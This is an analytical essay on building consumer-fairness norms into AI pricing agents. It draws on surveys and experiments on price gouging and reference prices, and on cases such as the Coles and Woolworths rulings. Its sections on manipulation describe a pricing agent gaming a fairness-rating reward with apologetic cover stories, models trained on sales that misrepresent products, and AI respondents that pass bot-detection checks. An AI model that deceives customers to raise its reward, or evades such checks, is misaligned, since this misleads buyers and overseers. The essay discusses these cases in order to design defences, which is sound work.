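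Kahneman and colleagues partly tested whether people act on these judgments by asking what they would do. In one sample, 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. In a separate sample, 69% said they would switch if the nearer store discriminated against its older workers. That case involves no price increase, so those respondents weren't just trying to save money. But both figures are statements of intent, and some people who say they would make a five-minute detour may not do it.

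People's threats to stop buying from a seller are also partly a reaction to the higher price itself. In the small survey about a new cash-machine fee that Eyster and colleagues report, 52% of those who thought the fee unfair said they would switch banks, but so did 35% of those who thought it fair. In *Grace Period is All You Need*, Jaillet, Podimata and Zhou (2024) found that people became less inclined to buy from a store after seeing it treat similar customers differently, but their online survey also measured intentions, not actual purchases.

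### Paying to punish a seller

In laboratory experiments, people give up real money to punish unfairness. In experiments that Kahneman and colleagues describe, most participants would forgo $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10. In another, students could split $12 equally with a stranger who had treated somebody else unfairly, or $10 equally with one who had been fair. About three-quarters chose the fair stranger, which cost each of them a dollar.

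Holz, Jiménez-Durán and Laguna-Müggenburg (2024), in *Estimating the Distaste for Price Gouging with Incentivized Consumer Reports*, tested this on real sellers in spring 2020. They offered about 1,400 Americans a choice between a $5 gift card and having the researchers report an Amazon seller to the Department of Justice for price gouging. The seller charged either $7.50 to $10 or $27.50 to $30 for hand sanitiser or a box of masks, which had cost $6 or $7 before the pandemic. The researchers then varied the card's value to find out how much each person would give up, and carried out one choice for one participant in ten. Participants never learned who the seller was, so they couldn't expect a refund or a lower price.

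More than three-quarters gave up money to report the seller. They sacrificed an average of $4.77 for prices in the lower range and $1.42 more for prices in the higher range. That difference is small given that the higher prices were more than three times the lower ones, which fits the earlier finding that people who see only one price increase give little weight to its size. Participants also disagreed about the cheaper sellers, with 17% giving up at least a dollar to *prevent* a report.

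In a second choice, participants could give up $5 to have the researchers buy the same product from such a seller and donate it to a hospital. For hand sanitiser, the share who did so was 24% lower when the seller's price was high, although the hospital would have received the same bottle. Some people apparently objected to the seller's profit itself, like the respondents who disliked the doll auction unless the money went to UNICEF. For masks, the price did not affect donations.

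This is good evidence that the disapproval is sincere, but some of it may not be about fairness. Many states had made even the lower prices illegal, so some participants may have wanted to enforce the law. It is also easier for people to give up a gift card they have never held than money they already have.

### How customers treat shops they use

*Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism* (Anderson and Simester, 2010) reports a 28-month randomised experiment with more than 50,000 customers. Customers who bought something and later saw the same retailer selling it for less bought less from the retailer afterwards, and many stopped buying altogether. The reaction was strongest among those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices. Average revenue from these customers fell by over $90, and the firm lost about $155,000 in profit, or roughly $3 for every customer in the experiment.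 Anderson and Simester found the same pattern at a second firm that sold different products.

These customers were reacting to a price cut, which the dual-entitlement formula always allows, so an agent could obey the formula and still drive people away by changing its prices too often. *Does Demand Fall When Customers Perceive That Prices Are Unfair* (Anderson and Simester, 2008) reports a test closer to the practices that surveys condemn, in which a mail-order firm charged more for large sizes of women's clothing. Customers who needed those sizes reacted badly to paying more than customers for small sizes, and further investigation suggested that they thought the premium unfair. The premium reduced gross profit by 6% to 8%. Like the tenant with a new job nearby, these customers could not easily choose the cheaper option, so the test is some evidence that people resist such treatment as well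 as condemn it.

Other evidence suggests that customers are more forgiving. *Price Variation Antagonism and Firm Pricing Policies* uses data from a firm that had tried several pricing schemes. With the average price held constant, demand was higher under the schemes in which prices varied more with demand, so any resentment must have mattered less than the chance to buy at a cheaper time. But a store that raises the price of shovels in storms and never lowers it at other times raises the average price and gives customers no such chance. In a laboratory market, *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination* found that customers bought less when they had to pay more than someone else, but price discrimination did not antagonise them in general. Sellers still avoided it when prices were public, perhaps because they expected a stronger reaction than they would have got.

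Customers who leave after a price increase may also come back. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, randomly assigned more than 800 vending machines to keep their usual prices or raise them by 3% or 6% for three to six months. Fewer customers came immediately after an increase, but their numbers recovered over the following months. People probably forgive a 6% increase at a vending machine sooner than an extra $12 for a shovel after a storm, so a store's customers could take longer to return.

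Sellers who expect repeat customers seem to raise prices less during shortages. In *Seller reputation and price gouging*, Cabral and Xu compared the prices of masks and hand sanitiser on Amazon in early 2020 with those of 2019. When supplies were scarcest, new sellers charged more than established ones by about 1.6 times the 2019 price, or about $16 more for a mask that had cost $10. Concern for reputation may explain this, though new sellers may also have paid more for their stock. Established sellers still raised their prices, so reputation restrained them at most partly.

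### The shortages that fair prices cause

Kahneman and colleagues predicted in 1986 that sellers who respect public judgments of fairness will hold their prices when demand jumps but costs do not, and that shortages will follow. When several versions of a product cost the same to supply, the most popular will sell out, as rooms in ski resorts do in peak weeks. They quote the ski industry's explanation: "If you gouge them at Christmas, they won't be back in March." They also expected prices to follow costs more closely than demand, and to rise more readily when costs go up than they fall when costs go down.

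Their best-documented example is the petrol shortage on the American West Coast in the spring and summer of 1920. Standard Oil of California, the dominant supplier, kept its prices steady and rationed petrol, although the government neither controlled prices nor threatened to. Petrol cost more in the East, where there was no shortage. Eastern companies had to pay more for crude oil, whereas Standard Oil of California produced its own and so had no higher cost to justify raising prices. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode concluded from the company's confidential documents that its officers cared about their public image and wanted to appear fair. Fairness may not have been their only motive, since the Supreme Court had broken up the company's parent nine years earlier, which gave them political reasons to avoid looking greedy.

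Managers describe their own pricing in similar terms. Eyster and colleagues compile surveys asking more than 12,000 firms in 14 countries why they keep prices steady. The most popular explanation was usually a tacit understanding with customers, "perhaps out of fairness". In the American survey, 64% of firms said customers do not tolerate price increases after a rise in demand, while 71% said customers do tolerate them after a rise in costs. Managers may prefer flattering explanations, but the 31 French bakers Eyster and colleagues interviewed gave specific examples. They raised bread prices when flour, utilities or wages cost more, but refused to do so at weekends, in the tourist season or when a local competitor was on holiday.

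### A worked example with 100 shovels

Suppose the hardware store has 100 shovels, which cost $12 each and usually sell for $20. Before the storm, 160 people want one at that price. The most each would pay is spread evenly from $20 to $52, so each $1 increase in the price puts off five of them. At $32, 100 buyers remain and the market clears.

| | Price stays at $20 | Price rises to $32 |
|---|---|---|
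| Store's profit | $800 | $2,000 |
| Buyers' gain (what they would have paid, less the price) | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Total gain | $2,400 | $3,000 |
| People who go without | 60, by chance | the 60 who would pay least |

The $20 column assumes that shovels are allocated at random. The average buyer would then have paid up to $36 and gains $16. At $32, the average buyer would have paid up to $42 and gains $10. Keeping the price at $20 therefore leaves buyers as a group $600 better off and the store $1,200 worse off. Their combined gain is $600 lower because about 38 shovels go to people who would not have paid $32 instead of to people who would have.

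Before they know who will be lucky, though, practically all 160 people can expect to do better at $20. Someone willing to pay up to $42 would certainly gain $10 at a price of $32. At $20, the same person has a 100 in 160 chance of gaining $22, worth $13.75 on average. People who object to storm prices may therefore understand their own interests quite well.

A queue can use up this $600 advantage. If each of the 100 buyers waits twenty minutes and values their time at $18 an hour, their waiting time is worth $600 in total, and 60 other people may have waited without being able to buy. An agent taking orders online could hold a lottery instead at almost no cost, although most of the Vancouver respondents who considered football tickets thought a queue was fairer.

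Whether the buyers' $600 outweighs the store's $1,200 depends on how much a dollar matters to each. *A Price Theory of Price Gouging* (Kominers and Dworczak, 2025) defines price gouging as a case in which lowering the price from the market-clearing level would increase total welfare. By this definition, $32 would be price gouging if an extra dollar did more than twice as much good for the buyers as for the store's owners.

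Economists usually object that at $20, nobody has a reason to bring in more shovels. Suppose a courier could deliver them before the storm for an extra $10 each, raising the cost to $22 a shovel. If the store had to sell them for $20, it would lose $2 on each and order none. If the price were $32, rivals from out of town could make $10 a shovel. They would keep arriving until the price fell to about $22, and 150 people would then have a shovel.

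If no rival can bring in shovels in time, the higher price does not increase the supply. The store itself has no reason to order more, because it could sell a 101st shovel only by cutting the price of all of them to $31.80. It would take in $31.80 for the extra shovel but lose 20 cents on each of the other hundred, so its revenue would rise by only $11.80, less than the $22 the shovel would cost it.

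Dual entitlement works better than a fixed price here because the store can add the courier's $10 and sell the extra shovels for $30. About 41 of the 60 people who had missed out would pay that, and the store would earn its usual $8 on each. With no rivals in reach, a store that followed the rule would supply 141 people, compared with 100 for a store free to charge whatever it liked. But a store has little to gain under the rule from planning ahead. If it keeps 60 spare shovels in case of a storm, it has to pay for storage in mild winters too, and the public may not accept that cost as a reason to charge more, just as people were less willing to pay for a hotel's empty rooms than for extra cleaning.

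Some fairness rules cost much less because they don't change the price. Jaillet and colleagues wanted to avoid serving one customer and turning away the next. In their scheme, a seller whose stock is nearly gone serves each new customer with high probability until it turns one away, and then it turns away everyone who follows. They prove that adding this to several standard sales algorithms costs almost no revenue when stock and customer numbers are large. A store with only 100 shovels, though, might finish with some unsold.

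### When restraint pays for itself

A seller who cares only about profit may still keep prices down if customers react strongly to unfairness. Eyster and colleagues model customers who value a product less when they think its markup over cost is high. Let ε be the percentage by which sales would fall after a 1% price increase if nobody cared about fairness, and φ the percentage by which the product loses value to customers when its markup rises by 1%. If customers know the seller's costs, sales actually fall by

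E = ε + (ε − 1)φ

per cent, and the most profitable price is E/(E − 1) times the cost. With ε = 3 and φ = 0, a shovel that costs $12 should sell for $18. With φ = 1, E is 5 and the best price is $15. Before a storm, however, people need a shovel too badly to refuse one over its markup, so any punishment has to come later.

How long customers stay away then matters as much as how many leave. Suppose each regular customer brings the store $60 of profit a year (an invented figure). Charging $32 for the 100 shovels earns an extra $1,200, which the store would lose again if 20 customers, one in eight of those who wanted a shovel, stayed away for a year. If customers came back after three months, as the vending-machine customers might, the store would have to lose 80 of them, or half, to cancel out the extra $1,200.

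An agent that judged its prices by the week's revenue would count the $1,200 but none of the later losses. In simulations based on the vending-machine experiment, Xu found that a firm could earn about 28% more by accounting for customers' memory of past prices than by relying on a standard price test. Most of the gain came from a more accurate model of demand, and planning prices over time added about 7 percentage points. Developers who want an agent to protect long-run profit therefore have to measure customers' behavior for months after a price change.

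Even an agent that plans for long-term profit has no commercial reason to be fair to customers who will never return. When Kahneman and colleagues asked how many mechanics in ten would make a cheap repair instead of selling an unnecessary part, respondents expected 3.6 to do so for a regular customer and 3.7 for a tourist. They apparently believed that some mechanics are honest even when dishonesty would lose them no business. An agent that only maximises profit would not hold back in that situation, so a shop beside a motorway would need to build in a fairness rule, and could expect to give up most of the $1,200 permanently.

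## How firms and agents could manipulate the judgments

A store that gives up $480 in a storm to satisfy a fairness rule could recover the money if people judged the higher price to be fair. It could manipulate the reference price or the cost used in the rule, what customers know about the sale, or the survey itself. An agent that tries many prices and messages and keeps whatever works may find the same tactics without anyone suggesting them.

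### Inflated reference prices

Suppose the hardware store's agent raises the price of shovels from $20 to $32 in September, when almost nobody buys one. In November it labels them "Was $32, now $26". If the agent takes the reference price p₀ from its latest price, the limit is $32, so $26 is well within it. Customers who see the label would probably approve too, because a $6 increase over last winter looks like a $6 discount.

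According to the University of Florida's *Score a discount on Amazon?* (2022), Jinhong Xie, Sungsik Park and Man Xie collected nearly half a million Amazon prices for more than 1,700 vacuum cleaners in 2016 and 2017. When a list price newly appeared beside the selling price, the selling price rose at the same time in 28% of cases. In those cases, buyers paid 23% more on average than a day earlier, yet the vacuum cleaners rose in Amazon's sales ranking. Within days the price dropped and the list price disappeared. Even an accurate list price could mislead buyers, because it appeared just as the selling price rose. An agent that experimented with prices and labels would have a strong reason to keep this combination, because it raises both margins and sales.

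It is reasonable for shoppers to respond to such tickets. *Discount pricing* points out that a high earlier price can indicate good quality, and that an unusual bargain gives a shopper little reason to search further. Both inferences are sensible as long as the earlier price was real.

In May 2026, the Federal Court of Australia ruled on fourteen price tickets from the supermarket chain Coles (*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Coles Supermarkets Australia Pty Ltd*, 2026). Coles had raised the price of each product, typically for four weeks or less, and then put the product on a "Down Down" promotion at a price lower than the raised one but the same as or higher than the original. Justice Michael O'Bryan found thirteen tickets misleading. The fourteenth, for dog food, gave no earlier price.

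In December, the same judge found against Woolworths, Coles's largest rival, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026). Morningstar's *Woolworths Shares Fall After Court Says It Misled Consumers on Pricing* (2026) reports that the regulator had alleged temporary price increases of at least 15% on 266 products, and that the judge considered the increases themselves commercially reasonable. Fels (2026) explains in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next* that Woolworths had typically charged the higher price for only three to four weeks.

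That last finding is a problem for dual entitlement because Coles's suppliers had also raised their prices. For example, a packet of biscuits normally sells for $4 (the figures are invented). The supplier charges $1 more, the shop charges $5 for four weeks, and a ticket then says "$4.50, was $5". The formula allows any price up to $5, so $4.50 is fair under it, but the ticket presents a 50-cent increase as a 50-cent cut. An agent therefore needs a rule about what it claims as well as a limit on what it charges.

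The judge decided that packaged groceries must have sold at the earlier price for at least twelve weeks. Coles's own policy had required the same until March 2022, when the company relaxed it because of perceived pressure from its closest competitor. Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe (2023) argue in *The Power of Revealing True Prices* that competition often has this effect. The US Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing its rules on deceptive prices more than fifty years ago because it assumed competition would keep sellers honest, and deceptive pricing has since spread.

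One proposed remedy is to print the price the shop charged most often over the previous three months. If a sofa cost $599 for ten weeks and $1,399 for two, a ticket advertising $599 as a reduction from $1,399 would also have to give $599 as the "true normal price". This was tested in an experiment with 900 participants, whose choices affected their pay. A high regular price made people significantly more likely to buy, and adding the true normal price eliminated the effect.

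An agent could still get around this by charging $32 for shovels from July to September. Developers can prevent that by setting p₀ to the price at which the store sold most units over the past year. If the store sold five shovels at $32 in summer and 300 at $20 last winter, p₀ would be $20.

### Invented and exaggerated costs

Under the dual-entitlement formula, a firm can raise its price by a dollar for each extra dollar of cost, but customers cannot check the cost. A store that pays a courier $1 a shovel but says it paid $3 can charge $23 instead of $21. Firms have an incentive to lie because twice as many people accepted the cash-machine fee when a higher cost justified it.

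Honest sellers have good reason to mention costs too. Eyster and colleagues describe a survey by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky, who asked 362 people in New Jersey to imagine that all prices and incomes had risen by about 25% in six months. A leather armchair they had planned to buy had gone from $400 to $500. They could afford it as easily as before, but 38% said they would be less likely to buy it and only 7% more likely. Eyster and colleagues think such buyers don't fully recognize that the seller's costs have risen. A rule against agents mentioning costs would therefore hurt sellers whose costs really had risen.

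Exaggerated costs are probably a bigger danger than invented ones, because they can look like ordinary accounting. A store can value its stock at today's wholesale price even if it paid less in spring, or leave out a rebate that the supplier pays at the end of the year. A chain can buy from its own subsidiary at a price it sets itself. Overheads are especially easy to exaggerate. Eyster and colleagues note that the research deals almost entirely with the cost of an extra unit, so developers have little evidence about how much of a store's rent people think the price of a shovel should cover.

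The obvious defence is to have the agent read costs from a ledger it can't edit, which contains only what the store paid for each item after rebates. Somebody outside the pricing team would compare a sample of entries with the suppliers' invoices. Publishing the cost breakdown would let customers check it too. The French bakers' trade union already explains the cost of bread and the reasons for any increase in minute detail. An audit would still miss a supplier who inflated an invoice and returned the extra money in some other form.

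### Small steps

An agent could deliberately exploit the way customers' idea of a normal price adapts to the prices they see. Raising the price of a shovel by 2% a month would take it from $20 to $32 in two years. If the agent surveyed customers each month about the latest increase, they would be judging a rise of only 40 to 60 cents.

Slow price increases can also distort what customers believe about costs. In one version of Eyster and colleagues' model, customers estimate the seller's cost by averaging their previous estimate with a fixed share of the current price. Suppose the two count equally (an invented weighting) and customers correctly think that a $20 shovel costs the store $12, or 60% of the price. If the price jumps to $32, 60% of it is $19.20, so their estimate rises to $15.60 and the price looks like slightly more than twice the cost.

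If the price rises to $32 at 2% a month, shoppers' estimate of the store's cost rises with it to about $18.80. The price then looks like 1.7 times the cost, almost the same as at the start, but the store still pays $12, so the true figure is 2.7. This calculation depends on an assumption about how shoppers think, and real shoppers may notice sooner.

As with ordinary drift, the defence is to measure every increase from the last price the rule allowed. If costs haven't changed, $20.40 is over the limit in the first month. Developers may want to allow small deviations so the agent can round prices, but the allowance must apply to the total increase, not to each step. Surveys about gradual increases should describe the whole change, from $20 two years ago to $32 now at the same cost. The agent could still gradually worsen terms the formula doesn't cover, for example by shortening the return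 period.

### Hidden facts

People can't object to price differences they don't know about. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Personalised Pricing*, report that most consumers think online shops should tell them when prices differ between customers. They argue that European data protection law already requires shops to disclose the most controversial forms of personalised pricing and to ask for consent first, but they found no sign that the industry did either. A customer who pays $26 for a shovel while somebody else pays $20 will therefore usually judge the sale without knowing about the lower price.

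Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on how people judge deals without such knowledge. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees to trade personal belongings and gave each a $100 budget. A Claude model interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then spent a week posting listings, haggling and closing deals on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone.

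Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

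Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. For the same item, it earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in markets where the average price was about $20. A seller using Opus against a buyer using Haiku could therefore expect about $5 more than if the models were swapped, a difference of a quarter of the average price. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The averages may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding promising deals.

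The participants' fairness ratings did not reflect this. They rated individual deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides and a score near either end meant unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. None of the participants knew which model had acted for them.

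These ratings don't show that people can't recognise a bad deal. A used bicycle has no fixed price, so $38 and $65 might both be fair. Participants saw the results of all four markets, including the prices, before rating them, but Anthropic hid the cause of the price differences. An average rating of 4 can also come from deals rated 2 and 6. The sample was small and self-selected. Participants worked at an AI company and had volunteered to trade with colleagues, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Most importantly, the agents served individuals, whereas a commercial agent bargains for a firm against the public, which may judge a firm's advantage more harshly.

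Even so, the experiment shows that ratings collected after a sale can fail to reflect a disadvantage worth an eighth of the price. A firm whose agent regularly outbargained its customers' cheaper agents could report excellent fairness scores. Customers probably couldn't make up for the disadvantage by telling their agents to bargain hard, since such instructions had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for sellers' asking prices.

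The natural defence is to tell the people who judge a deal which model represented each side. Researchers could repeat the experiment, give this information to half of the raters, and compare the answers. If informed raters called the same deals unfair, the firm would have to tell its customers or give up the advantage. If the answers stayed the same, the ratings of 4.05 and 4.06 would be much stronger evidence that people consider these deals fair.

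### Agents that learn to change the judgment

A firm that wants a fair agent may reward it for good fairness ratings. Suppose the agent chooses an action a and an accompanying message m. Its reward is π(a) + λs(a, m), where π is profit, s is the percentage of customers who rate the sale fair, and λ is the reward in dollars for each percentage point. The table sets λ at $8 and uses the opening example, in which the store has 40 shovels to sell. The ratings are invented except for the 18%, which is the share of respondents who accepted the storm price in the original survey.

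| What the agent does | Profit | Rated fair | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the price at $20 | $320 | 90% | $1,040 |
| Charges $32 without explanation | $800 | 18% | $944 |
| Charges $32 with an apology and a story about supply problems | $800 | 45% | $1,160 |

An agent that can't send messages does best by keeping the price at $20, as the firm intended, but one that can does best by charging $32 and telling the story. Lowering the price costs $480 and sending the message costs nothing, so the agent will prefer the message whenever customers find it even moderately convincing. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive them, because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a high reward.

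El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, observed a similar effect with sales. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write pairs of sales pitches from real Amazon product descriptions. Another model played twenty customers, who chose the pitch they preferred, and El and Zou trained each model on the winning pitches. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the customers thought of the pitches. El and Zou then used a separate model to check new pitches against the product descriptions. In one example, the untrained model did not say what a watch case was made of, while a trained one praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", which the description never mentioned.

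The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. The two figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%, although its sales barely improved. In a parallel task with social media posts, training made Llama less likely to spread disinformation.

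The result still matters because the models misrepresented products more often even though their instructions told them to be truthful, and because people chose the trained Llama's description over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. A firm would struggle to notice the change, since in a sample of 300 pitches it could expect to find about seven misrepresentations before training and eight afterwards.

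El and Zou rewarded agents for sales. The simulated customers saw only the pitch, so an agent could win sales by making the product sound better than it was. An agent rewarded for fairness ratings could mislead customers in much the same way if they rate a price after reading its explanation.

Developers can keep the agent from influencing the judgments by collecting them beforehand from people who never see its messages. As in the original proposal, u(a) is then the share of people who would call an action unfair, and the agent can't lower it by apologizing. The agent also must not write the description of its own action, or it will learn to label a price increase during a storm a "supplier adjustment". The description should come from the store's sales records. As long as sales remain part of the reward, the agent's pitches can still become less truthful, so something else has to check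 them against the product.

### AI-written survey answers

A firm could also corrupt the survey that sets its agent's limits, without changing the agent. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that gives itself an age, income and level of education, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. When asked to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17. Completing a survey costs about five cents and might pay $1.50.

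Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in national polls of about 1,600 people before the 2024 American election. Fairness surveys are easier to manipulate when the verdict is close. Suppose 53% of 1,070 real respondents call a price unfair and the threshold is one half. About 65 added respondents who all answered "fair" would bring the figure below 50%. If 82% objected, as they did to the snow shovel price, it would take about 685 added respondents, who would then make up nearly two-fifths of the sample.

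AI answers could mislead researchers even if nobody intended it. Westwood replicated an experiment on support for military strikes against democracies and other states. The AI guessed the hypothesis more than 84% of the time, and its answers supported that hypothesis 22 percentage points more strongly than those of the original human respondents. In an experiment on welfare, the difference was only 3 points. The snow shovel question is famous, so a language model would probably recognise it and give the textbook answer. A survey contaminated with AI answers might then keep confirming the 1986 results after public opinion had changed.

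Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a managed panel, where the company tracks each member's identity, devices and behaviour over many surveys. Two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that runs such a panel. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not human. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, it flagged about 16% of 400 responses. Westwood replied that outsiders can't verify these results because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool.

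Both sides could be right, since Westwood tested what is possible and Prolific measured what was happening at the time. A firm with money at stake in one verdict also has a stronger motive to cheat than someone filling in surveys for $1.50. For the verdicts that matter most, developers should therefore recruit people by post from a list of addresses, as Westwood suggests, or telephone them, as Kahneman and colleagues did. Verifying members' identities doesn't guarantee honest answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a worldwide trade in which people fill in surveys dishonestly for money and buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker IDs.

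### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments gathered before the sale and apart from the agent's messages | Apologies and stories that win approval for the same price | False reference prices and costs, hidden facts, corrupted surveys |
| Informed respondents | Short-lived "was" prices, slow increases, undisclosed price differences | False information, facts nobody thought to include, AI-written answers |
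| Audited costs | Invented and padded costs | Misleading discounts after real cost increases, undisclosed price differences |
| Verified panels | Most AI-written answers | Paid human fraud, and any deception of honest respondents |

The Coles tickets would have passed three of these defences, because the public had long accepted that a shop may pass on higher costs, the costs were real, and a verified panel would have accepted the increase too. Only respondents who knew how long the "was" price had lasted could have seen the problem.

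Justice O'Bryan reasoned this way. Most shoppers form no conscious belief about how long a product sold at its earlier price, so the judge asked what an ordinary consumer would think if told. The judge concluded that this consumer would believe the discount was genuine if the period was twelve weeks, but not if it was materially shorter. The judge reached this answer without a survey and called it a question "on which reasonable minds may differ". Developers could survey shoppers by telling separate groups that the earlier price had lasted four, eight or twelve weeks, then asking whether the discount was genuine.

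Informed respondents are therefore the most valuable of the four, but the firm shouldn't choose what they are told. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of the agent's decisions each month. For each decision, the auditor would describe the price history, the cost, what other customers paid and what data the agent used, then ask respondents whether it was fair and what else they would want to know.

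With 300 decisions a month, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a practice that affected 1% of sales, but only a 26% chance if it affected 0.1%. An agent that exploited only the few customers who couldn't go elsewhere might escape notice for months, so the auditor should deliberately include more of the sales in which someone paid well above the usual price.

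## How survey findings could be written into an agent

The hardware store's agent has to set a price in a situation that no survey respondent has judged, with that store's particular stock and forecast. Developers have to turn the percentages from a few dozen survey questions into a specification that covers any price the agent might consider, and in doing so they make choices that the public has not been asked about.

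### From ratings to a specification

The cases should come from what the agent would do. Developers could have it plan prices for a month with profit as its only goal, without carrying the plans out, and collect the changes it proposes. These would probably include delivery fees, bundles and minimum orders, on which the 1986 surveys offer little guidance.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied agents that buy things for shoppers, using a design that limits the number of cases. They began with a purchase in which every circumstance was favourable, changed one fact at a time, such as whether the shopper could return the item, and added a few cases with two changes. A seller's survey might vary whether costs have risen, fallen or stayed the same, whether demand has jumped, whether the customer has another shop nearby, and whether the store explains its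 price. Covering every combination takes 24 cases, while changing one fact at a time takes six. With 1,070 answers per case and five cases per person, the full survey would need about 5,100 respondents and the smaller one about 1,300. But respondents to the smaller survey would never see a case where costs and demand have both risen, as often happens in a storm.

The respondents should include people who would have bought a shovel at the usual price and now go without. A survey of the store's customers would miss many of them.

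Developers then have to decide how much agreement to require. If the agent could act only where at least 80% of the public accepted the action, it could not even pass on the higher cost of lettuce, to which 21% objected. If it had to hold back only where at least 80% objected, it could raise the price of peanut butter already on the shelf, which 79% called unfair. Between these extremes, fewer verdicts depend on the threshold. Lowering the share of objectors needed to forbid an action from a half to a third would rule out the car dealer's withdrawn discount and the table factory's decision to keep its whole saving, but it would also rule out the higher rent for a building with a costlier foundation, to which 38% objected.

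Respondents sided with the factory by 53% to 47%. If about 100 people answered, there is roughly one chance in four that most of the public objected. A larger survey could establish which side was ahead, but nearly half of the factory's customers would still think it had treated them unfairly. Recording this as public approval would be misleading. Shimizu and colleagues keep the whole distribution of answers to each case instead of the majority's answer, and a pricing specification should do the same. Where opinion is split, the agent can look for a milder action, such as passing on half of the saving. If there is none, the firm has to make the decision itself and not attribute it to the public.

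A large majority is also more likely to hold if the question is reworded. Describing the car dealer's price differently moved opinion by 29 points. A shift of that size would still leave a majority against the snow shovel price (82%) and the landlord who exploited his tenant's new job (91%), but not against the higher apple price (63%). One workable arrangement therefore uses two thresholds. The agent must not do what more than two-thirds of respondents call unfair, it may do what fewer than a third call unfair, and it asks a person about anything in between.

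The same survey answers can support different rules. Kahneman and colleagues drew a rule about profit, dual entitlement, from the answers about snow shovels. Jaillet and colleagues cite the same 82% to support a rule about timing, under which similar customers who arrive close together should have similar chances of buying. The probability that the store serves customer *v* but turns away customer *u* may not exceed α|*u* − *v*|, where *u* and *v* are their places in the order of arrival and α is a small number. Applied to prices, this idea would count against a jump from $15 to $20 overnight but not against a rise of a few cents per customer, while dual entitlement forbids both.

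Developers can choose between such rules by fitting them to some of the cases and checking their predictions on the rest. Someone who had derived dual entitlement from the shovel and lettuce cases would have correctly predicted the verdict on the apples. They would not have predicted the objection to the grocery chain that charged more in a town without competitors, because the chain never raised a price.

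Every term in the rule needs a definition, a source of data and a fallback. The reference price can come from past sales and the cost from a ledger the agent can't edit, as the defences against manipulation require. If the ledger has no entry for an item, the agent should assume the item's cost hasn't risen. The price has to include every compulsory charge. Otherwise the agent could keep a shovel at $15 and add a $5 handling fee.

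Each exception needs its own survey evidence and should depend on a fact that somebody can check. Most respondents accepted the doll auction when the proceeds went to UNICEF, so a store could let its agent hold charity auctions if the accounts show that the charity gets the money. The agent shouldn't be able to add exceptions itself, because it would have an incentive to find one for every profitable price.

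The last step is to decide when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, requires an agent and its user to agree on this in advance, along with the goals the agent may pursue and the side effects it may cause. OpenAI also warns against asking about trivial actions, because people start approving everything out of habit. A shop's agent could ask when opinion is split, when no surveyed case resembles the action, or when its records conflict. It should keep the last permitted price until somebody answers.

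A separate program should decide whether the agent must confirm before buying. Shimizu and colleagues had fifteen people judge 270 purchases, and the most common answer was that the agent should confirm first. The sixteen models they tested often went ahead anyway, even when they had recorded that important product information was missing.

### A worked example with old and new stock

Suppose a store normally sells 70 shovels a week at $15 each. It has 100 in stock, 50 bought at $10 each and 50 bought after the wholesale cost rose to $12. The forecast has tripled demand, so 210 people now want a shovel at $15.

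The dual-entitlement limit rises with the extra cost but not with the extra demand, so the store may charge $15 for an old shovel and $17 for a new one. The table compares this with other readings of the rule.

| Reading | Old stock | New stock | Profit on 100 shovels | Survey evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shovel's own cost counts | $15 | $17 | $500 | Fits the lettuce and peanut butter verdicts |
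| The average cost counts | $16 | $16 | $500 | None |
| No increase while total profit is above normal | $15 | $15 | $400 | None |
| The replacement cost counts | $17 | $17 | $600 | 79% objected in the peanut butter case |
| The percentage markup stays the same | $15 | $18 | $550 | None beyond the extra cost itself |

The first reading fits the evidence best but is awkward in a shop, because customers would see identical shovels at two prices. If the store sold the old ones first, the fiftieth customer would pay $15 and the fifty-first $17. A single price of $16 avoids this and earns the same profit, although half of the buyers pay $1 more than the cost of their shovel justifies. Whether people would accept that depends on why they objected to the peanut butter price. They should accept $16 if they minded the grocer's extra profit, since the store still makes an average of $5 a shovel, but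 not if they thought that old stock should keep its old price.

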